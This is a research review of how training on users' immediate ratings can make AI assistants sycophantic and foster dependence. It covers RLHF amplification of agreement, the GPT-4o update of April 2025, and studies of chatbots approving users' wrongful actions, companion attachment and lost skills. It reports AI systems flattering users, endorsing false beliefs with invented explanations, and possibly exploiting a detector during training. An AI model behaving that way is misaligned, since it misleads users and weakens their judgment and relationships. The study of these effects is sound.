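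Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider actively testing users for biases in how they perceive results, which are different from present bias. Suppose a user mistakes half of all unhelpful replies for helpful ones. A kind of reply that helps 40% of the time then seems to help 70% of the time. The user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whom it helps 70% of the time, so no record of their choices can tell the two apart. If the bias grows with the user's confidence, however, a run of deliberate failures can reveal it, because a biased user carries on after an unbiased one would have given up. The test can fail for biases that do not depend on belief, and running it means giving people bad replies on purpose.

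### What other data could add

An observer can learn about the student's β from a single choice made a day ahead. At that point β cancels out, so the student picks the hint only if L is greater than 4. If the student picks it, an observer who already knows that βL is 3 can infer that β is below 0.75. This inference holds only if nothing else changed overnight.

Goals stated in advance can serve the same purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to stay and comparing the answer with how long they actually stay. In the example with p = 0.8, users want 5 items and consume 9. The gap of 4 equals p/(1 − p), so p can be calculated from it. They also suggest offering breaks. If many users leave as soon as a break gives the planning system a chance to act, the content is probably moreish.

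Return visits are easier to collect. If visits get longer while fewer people come back, rising moreishness is a likely cause. In *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of returns to estimate how much users value what they saw. They assume that an impulsive visit makes another visit more likely only for a short time, while a useful one has a lasting effect. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, they prove the two influences can be separated, and their method works on artificial data. But they leave out long-term addiction, and the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues found habits that lasted for weeks. A person who returns daily for reassurance would look like a satisfied user. OpenAI faces the same ambiguity when it treats daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

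Later ratings give a second measurement of the same item. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it afterward, but the researchers assume that enrichment counts for more in the rating. For example, a solution might have an enrichment value of 2 and a temptation value of 8, while a hint has the reverse. If enrichment has a weight of 25% in choices and 75% in ratings, the solution scores 6.5 to the hint's 3.5 in choices, and the scores are reversed in ratings. An observer who knew the weights could work out both values for each option. The method did well in simulations, including one based on real film ratings, but the choices in that test were also simulated, so it did not check whether temptation really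 affects people's ratings less than their choices.

Even if an assistant knew a user's goals perfectly, the most enriching reply would not always be the best one to offer, because the user might not make use of it. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service and returned it unwatched four months later. Likewise, a student who gets only hints may switch to another assistant that gives full solutions. A partly worked solution might teach less than a hint, but if it kept the student from switching, the student would learn more overall.

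## Sycophancy as a test of the argument

An assistant is sycophantic if it agrees with or affirms a user when the facts or good judgment do not warrant it. If the argument against judging replies one at a time is right, we should expect judges to prefer sycophantic replies when they read them, training on those ratings to make the assistant more sycophantic, and the harm to come later, when nobody is rating. If a better-informed judge would have rejected a reply at once, the original judge probably erred because they lacked a fact, not because they neglected the future.

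### Agreement, approval and warmth

Most early research measured agreement with factual claims. For example, a user says that Nice is the capital of France, and the assistant confirms it. Such errors are easy to score because the claim can be checked against a correct answer.

An assistant can also approve of what a user has done or plans to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. In their example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies that the user did what was right for them. This reply excuses the user, but a test of factual agreement would not count it as sycophantic because it contradicts the user's statement.

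Warmth is a matter of tone, so a friendly reply can tell users that they behaved badly. Making an assistant sound less friendly does not necessarily make it less sycophantic, because it can still tell them, coldly, that they were right.

### Whether judges prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, which date from 2023 and have since been replaced. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

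To find out whether human judgments were partly responsible for sycophancy, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labeled each pair of replies for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, friendlier or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature influenced the judges. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of their choices, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. But no single feature had much effect, since between two otherwise equal replies, the one with a given feature won at most about 56% of the time.

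Sharma and colleagues also collected new judgments about 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected the misconception, with an explanation, and one that endorsed it. The researchers generated 4,096 endorsements of each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, which made the endorsements unusually persuasive. One endorsed the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and explained away NASA's images of a white sun with an invented story about camera filters. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher in 45% of the hardest cases.

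This looks like error rather than impatience. The crowdworkers were judging replies to other people, and they could not check the story about the filters because they had no internet access.

### When training makes an assistant more sycophantic

If replies differed only in whether they matched the user's beliefs, training would turn a 56% preference for matching replies into an assistant that gives them 77% of the time. This assumes a penalty of strength 0.2, as in the earlier example of reassurance.

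Real replies differ in many ways at once, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for this more general case. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user. Let r be the reward model's score and b the strength of training, which equals 1 divided by the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(b·r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The change in the rate of agreement is therefore:

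change = Cov(A, e^(b·r)) / E[e^(b·r)]

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's replies. Agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing replies have a higher average value of e^(b·r) than corrections. If p is the starting rate of agreement, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages for agreeing and correcting replies, the formula becomes:

change = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀)

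Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 1, and every correction scores 0.5. With b = 1, M₁ is 2.72 and M₀ is 1.65, so agreement rises from 30% to 41%. In the second row of the table, agreeing replies still score 1, but 90% of corrections are curt and score 0, while the other 10% are excellent and score 2.

| Scores of the corrections | Agreement before training | After training with b = 1 | After training with b = 5 |
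|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 30% | 41% | 84% |
| 90% score 0, 10% score 2 | 30% | 42% | 3% |

In the second row, the average correction scores only 0.2, so moderate training favors agreement. Stronger training concentrates on the highest-scoring replies, which are the excellent corrections, and agreement almost disappears. So stronger training toward high scores does not always increase sycophancy.

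The factor p(1 − p) also matters. If the starting model never agrees with a falsehood, p is zero and preference training cannot make it start, so any tendency that this training amplifies must come from earlier stages. Sharma and colleagues found such a tendency in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that learning from ordinary text and imitating sample answers had contributed. Reinforcement learning then increased some forms of sycophancy. But when the researchers instead generated several replies from a related model and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

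The scores come from judges' choices, but simply counting those choices can be misleading. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of all comparisons. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, the typical agreeing reply scores only 0.41 above a correction and the absurd one scores 4.6 below, so the average agreeing reply scores slightly less than a correction. Very weak training would therefore make agreement a little rarer, even though judges chose it more often than not. Stronger training would make agreement more common by dropping the absurd replies and keeping the typical ones.

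Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models favor agreement with a mistaken user. They took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken suggestion or challenge, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. For roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then generated several new replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

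The measured share is less certain than the mathematics. The model wrote one set of replies under an instruction to support the user and the other under an instruction to be accurate. The two sets may therefore also have differed in tone, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to that. Some prompts are also odd tests of false belief, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models were small public ones. They favored correction on most prompts, so judges' preference for agreement is a problem on many questions but not a general rule.

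Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of each reply that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/b) × log(M₁/M₀), or zero if M₁ is not larger than M₀

In the first row of the table, a penalty of 0.5 brings agreeing replies down to the same score as corrections and keeps agreement at 30%. In the second row with b = 5, no penalty is needed. They prove that, among all policies that do not raise the rate of agreement, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty does not reduce the sycophancy already there at the start.

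They have not tested the correction in training, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply agrees by implication or selective emphasis. An assistant in training may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Developers must also know which prompts contain a false belief. That is feasible for a belief about muscle and fat, but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with their sister and only the user's side is available.

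### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how giving more weight to users' immediate reactions can contribute to sycophancy. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

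OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. A small number of users compared the new model with the old one and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

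OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI, which had access to the training data, thus gave a diagnosis close to the critics' own.

Other details fit the diagnosis less well. The signal that had restrained sycophancy was also a reward signal. OpenAI does not explain what it measured, but if it scored single replies, as reward models usually do, judging single replies can discourage sycophancy as well as encourage it. The problem also became obvious within a weekend, so OpenAI did not need months of follow-up to detect it. Reward signals may not have been the only cause, either. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said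 that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says that changing the system prompt removed much of the harm, though a new prompt can suppress a behavior that the old one did not cause.

The thumbs signal may have been especially risky because users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings produce more sycophantic assistants than independent ratings do, since users are likely to share any misconception in their prompts and to favor a reply that confirms it. No one seems to have tested this. If it is correct, using contractors who did not write the prompts would reduce this kind of sycophancy, even if they looked no further ahead than users do.

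After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimizing sycophancy.

Later reports give more detail about distress and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65 to 80%. With that release, OpenAI also introduced tests for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. By August 2026, it was using simulated users to test conversations about mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the model should not encourage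 exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. In difficult conversations chosen to test emotional reliance in users under 18, GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests check for serious failures under OpenAI's own rules, so an assistant could pass all of them and still tell an adult too readily that they were right in an ordinary argument.

### How often models approve of what users do

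Cheng and colleagues measured ordinary approval in 11 models. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. An AI judge labeled replies to the requests and statements by whether they explicitly endorsed the user's action, explicitly rejected it or did neither. For the Reddit posts, the models had to say whether the writer was at fault.

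The paper's best-known finding is that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often than humans". This figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio of 149 model endorsements to every 100 human ones, as shown by the detailed counts that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published in an earlier version under the same title. On the requests for advice, 39% of the human replies that took a clear position endorsed the user, compared with an average of 87% for the models, which ranged from 77 to 94%. The gap is 48 points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did.

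The figure of 49 appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results from the three sets of prompts. Only the first compares models with people who were free to answer either way. The second is the share of Reddit posts on which models excused the writer, and the human figure there is zero because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned. The third is the rate at which models endorsed the harmful acts, with no human answers for comparison.

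These rates also leave out most replies, because between 57% and 86% of the models' answers to the requests for advice, and 68% of the human answers, neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. When all replies are counted, the models explicitly endorsed the user 25% of the time on average, and people did so 12% of the time. The ratio is still about two to one, but the gap shrinks to 13 percentage points. Two of the smaller models endorsed the user about as rarely as people did.

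The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they do not describe the models of late 2026. The GPT-4o version in the study dated from November 2024, so the results show that sycophancy was common outside the withdrawn update. That version excused a group who had left their trash bags hanging from a tree branch in a park without bins, and praised their intention to clean up. Reddit readers had pointed out that visitors to such parks should take their trash home.

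GPT-5 was no better than this older model on the requests for advice, despite the advances OpenAI reported. Both endorsed the user in 91% of the replies that took a clear position, and GPT-5 took a clear position more often. On the harmful acts, GPT-5's endorsement rate was lower, at 57% compared with 67% for the older model. A developer can therefore make progress on its own measures of sycophancy while its model still endorses users' actions very often.

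### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute, such as one in which a man announces his wife's pregnancy during Christmas at his brother's home, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their past with an AI model for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to approve or to disapprove of the participant's actions.

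The table shows the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
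| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Repair meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. When the model had disapproved of them, 75% of these messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% when it had approved. In the first and third experiments, participants trusted the model's ability and integrity more when it approved of them.

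A warm tone did not significantly change how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less and rated its advice lower when the researchers attributed it to an AI rather than a person, but its approval influenced them just as much. This makes it less likely that skepticism of AI will protect users.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they compared an approving model only with a disapproving one. In the live chat, the researchers told the disapproving model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore combine the effects of approval and condemnation, and may reveal little about how either compares with balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants unsurprisingly rated approval higher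 than blame, but they might have liked a fair and thoughtful reply just as much as approval.

It is also uncertain who was right in the real conflicts, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous cases, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The disapproving model may have persuaded some participants to apologize when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because Reddit readers had found the writer at fault in each, though their verdicts reflect only one community's standards.

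The experiments also fit a mistaken belief better than present bias. An impatient person would know they owed an apology but put it off because apologizing is unpleasant, whereas these participants became more convinced that they had done nothing wrong. The approving model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or take their point of view into account, so participants may have missed a relevant fact. Showing judges the other side of the story might correct their ratings immediately. Waiting might not help, because a person who never apologizes may never find out how the other person would have responded.

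### From one conversation to many

Participants stated their intentions immediately after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether they later apologized. A half-point drop on a seven-point scale could fade by the next morning. It could also grow if the person returned to the assistant after each new argument, which is plausible because participants were more willing to use it again. Alternatively, users could tire of constant approval and stop taking it seriously. A separate three-week study of sycophantic AI provides more direct evidence about these longer-term effects.

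Users complained when GPT-4o's sycophancy became blatant, but quieter approval is harder to notice. Counting all replies, the November 2024 version had already endorsed users' actions about one and a half times as often as people did. When participants in the experiments described the AI in their own words, 7% of those who had received approval called it objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% among those who had received disapproval.

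## Dependence as a test of the argument

The fourth premise is that the harms of pleasing replies add up over many turns and that users do not correct them. One conversation is not enough to test this, but since 2025 several research teams have followed people through weeks of use or measured how well they managed after losing access to an assistant. The risks depend on the kind of use. Someone who turns to an assistant for company or advice may neglect other people or stop trusting their own judgment, while someone who uses it for work or study may lose skills or never acquire them.

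### When reliance becomes dependence

Relying on an assistant is often harmless or useful. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill but no control over their life. Reliance becomes dependence when it weakens skills, relationships or the ability to do without the assistant, and the person needs or values what they lose. An accountant who lets an assistant add fractions loses very little, but a child who does the same may never be ready for algebra.

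Researchers often measure dependence with questionnaires modeled on the criteria for drug addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, count at least four such scales for ChatGPT. They caution against calling heavy or habitual use an addiction without convincing evidence of harm and impaired control. Definitions also vary across the studies described in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), a review of research on problematic AI use. These studies look for difficulty in stopping, a feeling of incompleteness without access, or growing amounts of time with the system, and a person could easily show only one of these signs. Even *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), which treats chatbots as a possible setting for behavioral addiction, describes the evidence on psychiatric harm as limited, with the most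 direct evidence coming from case reports and conceptual papers.

The scales may also miss what users mean by dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent but did not score as dependent on existing scales. Participants described dependence as a mixture of constant use, a wish for efficiency and a habit of handing tasks to chatbots. A study that asks only about attachment or distress could therefore miss people who believe they can no longer write an email without a chatbot.

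### Three weeks of personal advice

Cheng and colleagues' experiments on approval ended after a single exchange and compared an approving model only with a disapproving one. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems in five studies with 3,075 participants in total. In the longest study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics that involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because approval is most likely to do harm there.

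Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. They leaned toward people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference is 19% of the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.19). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would lean further toward AI about 55% of the time.

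People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by their assistant as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this makes ordinary conversation less satisfying by comparison. This is plausible, but the satisfaction result was exploratory. The group without AI also did not answer the weekly questions, so we can't tell whether the sycophantic assistant lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

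These results show an effect that lasts for weeks, which is weaker than the premise requires. The difference in advice-seeking appeared early and persisted, with no sign that it kept growing. The feeling of being understood by the assistant did grow, and it grew faster in the sycophantic group. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on the other three main outcomes, which were how well understood participants felt by other people, how humble they were about their own opinions, and how favorably they rated themselves against the average person. The groups' emotional well-being did not differ either.

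A further experiment with 1,099 people tested whether one sycophantic conversation about a conflict makes users think worse of the other person. Compared with a neutral assistant, it did not make users blame the other person more or make them less able to take that person's perspective. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from their disapproving model, although the two teams asked different questions.

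The shorter studies help explain why approval appeals to people. When 228 participants considered a personal problem, they cared much more about emotional support and recognition from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73), but not for information. In a third group of 592, people who had just talked to the sycophantic assistant expected that a friend, relative or partner would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The second result could mean that the assistant had displaced a useful conversation, or that it had helped.

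Finally, 500 people tried all three assistants for three turns each, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. So most users did not correct for sycophancy even when they could easily choose another assistant. But they chose before any consequences had appeared, much as a judge does in training, and nobody asked them again after a month. A developer who trained a single assistant on these choices would also override the preferences of the 45% who chose one of the others.

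### Wanting a companion more and liking it less

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being driven to seek it again). The two usually go together, but a person's desire for something can grow even as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens with AI companions.

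The researchers made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B using steering vectors, which are sets of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The versions ranged from cold and formal to ones that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants talked about personal matters and others about government policy.

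In the first conversation, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cool, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cool ones. They never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those that developers typically use in training, overestimate long-term approval. This directly supports the argument, but the warm versions were still ahead after four weeks, so a developer who waited that long for ratings would still see a preference for them, though a weaker one.

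Meanwhile, signs of wanting increased. Averaged over the month, users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended. By the end of the month, their intention to seek AI companionship was 5.8 points higher than in the cool group. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the assistant's warmth made no significant difference to this intention a month later. The effect on intention therefore seems to need repeated conversations, so it is the clearest evidence that harms can build up. Sadness also rose faster with the warm versions, but mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

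Repeated use changed people's preferences here. This is a different problem from present bias, and a later rating would not reveal it.

The experiment also shows the limits of the danger. Participants liked moderately warm versions best and reacted against the warmest one, so users do correct some excess. That leaves little comfort about ordinary products, because the typical model released in 2025 was closest in warmth to the version that created the most attachment. Individual reactions varied widely:

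| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked and wanted the AI more | 45% |
| Liked and wanted it less | 18% |
| Liked it more without wanting it more | 14% |
| Wanted it more while liking it less | 23% |

The last group is the worrying one. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cool one. Comparing warm versions used for personal talk with cool versions used for politics, it was about one extra person for every 11.

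Four weeks with a warm version had no discernible effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who talked about personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. These results suggest that the main drawback of an AI companion is that it takes time from things that might do more good. Participants also felt less understood by the AI as the month went on, whereas participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues felt more understood. The two studies used different models and topics, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical.

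### Heavy users and lonely users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT itself. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 981 people who used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

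People who used ChatGPT longer each day finished the trial lonelier, socialized less, and reported more emotional dependence and compulsive use. This is the trial's most alarming result, but the evidence for it is the weakest because participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may just as easily have led them to use the chatbot more. The researchers adjusted for each person's loneliness at the start, but not for everything that happened to them during the month.

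The random assignments give less support to the idea that a more appealing assistant does more harm. Among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the engaging voice led people to use ChatGPT for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and a comparison at equal times leaves out any harm the voice did by prolonging use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

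Average loneliness fell a little over the four weeks, as did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Most participants reported little dependence, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the more than 2,500 people who joined the study dropped out, and they may have reacted differently from those who stayed.

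Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also tracked heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode outside the trial. For most of them, signs of emotional involvement stayed level or declined, but a small group showed steady increases. Such dependence may therefore be serious for a few people but barely visible in an average.

### Answers, hints and giving up

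For work and learning, researchers can measure harm more directly by taking the assistant away and testing people without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group practiced with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it would give the full solution on request. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty, so the researchers counted a skip as giving up.

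| Task | Solved: had AI / never had AI | Effect on solving (d) | Skipped: had AI / never had AI | Effect on skipping (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The top row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weaker participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 people from the group without AI and only 6 from the group with it. The improved design used a test before practice instead, and the effect on solving fell by more than half. The effect on giving up was then too small to distinguish from chance, although it reappeared in the reading task.

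In the improved fractions experiment, participants who had AI also reported how they had used it. The table compares their results on the final problems with those of people who never had AI.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| None | 12% | 89% | 7% |
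| Never had AI | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers solved fewer problems than people who asked for hints (d = 0.30) and skipped more (d = 0.31). This fits the homework example. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may be due more to the people than to the hints. Those who ignored the AI solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. Neither group received help, so that difference must be due to the people or to chance. The four groups had similar scores before practice, but those scores were based on only three easy problems. Hint users also did no better than people who had practiced alone.

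An experiment that assigns people to different assistants avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues cite one by Bastani and others, in which high school students practiced mathematics with GPT-4. Ordinary assistance lowered students' scores when they later worked without it, but a tutoring version that guided them through problems reduced the harm.

The experiments show that a session can go better by every immediate measure and still leave people less able, or less willing, to do the next problem alone. Ten or fifteen minutes of help probably did not make anyone lose the ability to add fractions. People who copied answers missed practice that the others had, and they may have been annoyed at suddenly losing a convenient tool. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so asking for the answers was also a sensible way to finish a dull task. Nobody tested them again the next day, so the experiments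 do not show whether the effect lasts.

### How skill and reliance move together

Whether such small losses accumulate depends on what people do next. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person with skill θ (theta), who delegates a share p of their tasks to an assistant with skill a. All three numbers lie between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change over time as follows:

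rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [ (1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [ (1 − θ)² − (1 − a)² ]

People gain skill from the tasks they still do themselves, while delegation lowers it at a rate set by Δ (delta). The squared terms represent the person's and the assistant's errors, so delegation rises at a rate set by κ (kappa) whenever the assistant does better work than the person.

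If the person always delegated the same share p of tasks, their skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), wherever it started. With Δ = 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is 0.54. When delegation responds to results, the person instead either becomes fully skilled and delegates nothing, or loses all their skill and delegates everything.

Suppose the assistant has a skill of 0.5, κ is 3, and the person starts with a skill of 0.4. If they begin by delegating 20% of their tasks, they overtake the assistant and eventually become fully skilled. If they begin with 30%, their skill rises to about 0.43, but delegation rises faster, and their skill then falls to zero. Yet in the second case the assistant looks helpful at first, because it immediately reduces the average error from 0.36 to 0.33.

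A better assistant makes the second outcome more likely, because the person takes longer to overtake it, but also less harmful while the assistant is available. Someone who delegates everything has an average error of 0.25 if the assistant's skill is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.9. At 0.9, almost all of the loss is in what the person can do alone. Whether this is dependence or useful reliance depends on whether they need the skill themselves.

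Huang and Vishnoi offer the model as a guide to possible patterns and did not fit it to data about real people. The complete loss of skill follows from their assumption that an unused skill decays to zero. Their main analysis leaves out what people learn from reading the assistant's answers, although they report similar patterns when they include this learning.

### Whether people foresee their own reliance

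In the earlier homework example, awareness of present bias did not help the student because one evening's choice had no effect on the next. That changes if skill carries over. Suppose there are two evenings, and using a hint on the first makes a hint easier to work from on the second, raising its immediate value from 2 to 3.5. As before, a solution is worth 6 immediately, each hint adds 6 at a later exam, and the student counts everything later at half its value.

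On the second evening, the student chooses a hint if they took one the night before (3.5 + 3 = 6.5, against 6 for a solution) and a solution otherwise (6, against 2 + 3 = 5 for a hint). A sophisticated student foresees this on the first evening. They take the hint, because a hint now is worth 2 + 0.5 × (6 + 9.5) = 9.75, while a solution now, followed by another, is worth 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9. A naive student believes they will take a hint on the second evening in any case, so they value a solution now at 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, more than the 9.75 for a hint. Because they don't foresee that one solution will lead to another, they take the solution on both evenings and end up with a total of 12, while the sophisticated student gets 17.5.

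*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they don't. The study used 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. People who only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of them. Another group, who did the tasks with GPT-4o available, used it for 47%. For the easiest tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%.

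People also overestimated how much time AI would save them. They predicted an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving too small to distinguish from chance. They accurately estimated how long they would take alone but thought they would be twice as fast with AI as they were. On the easiest tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, largely because they had to write or paste a prompt.

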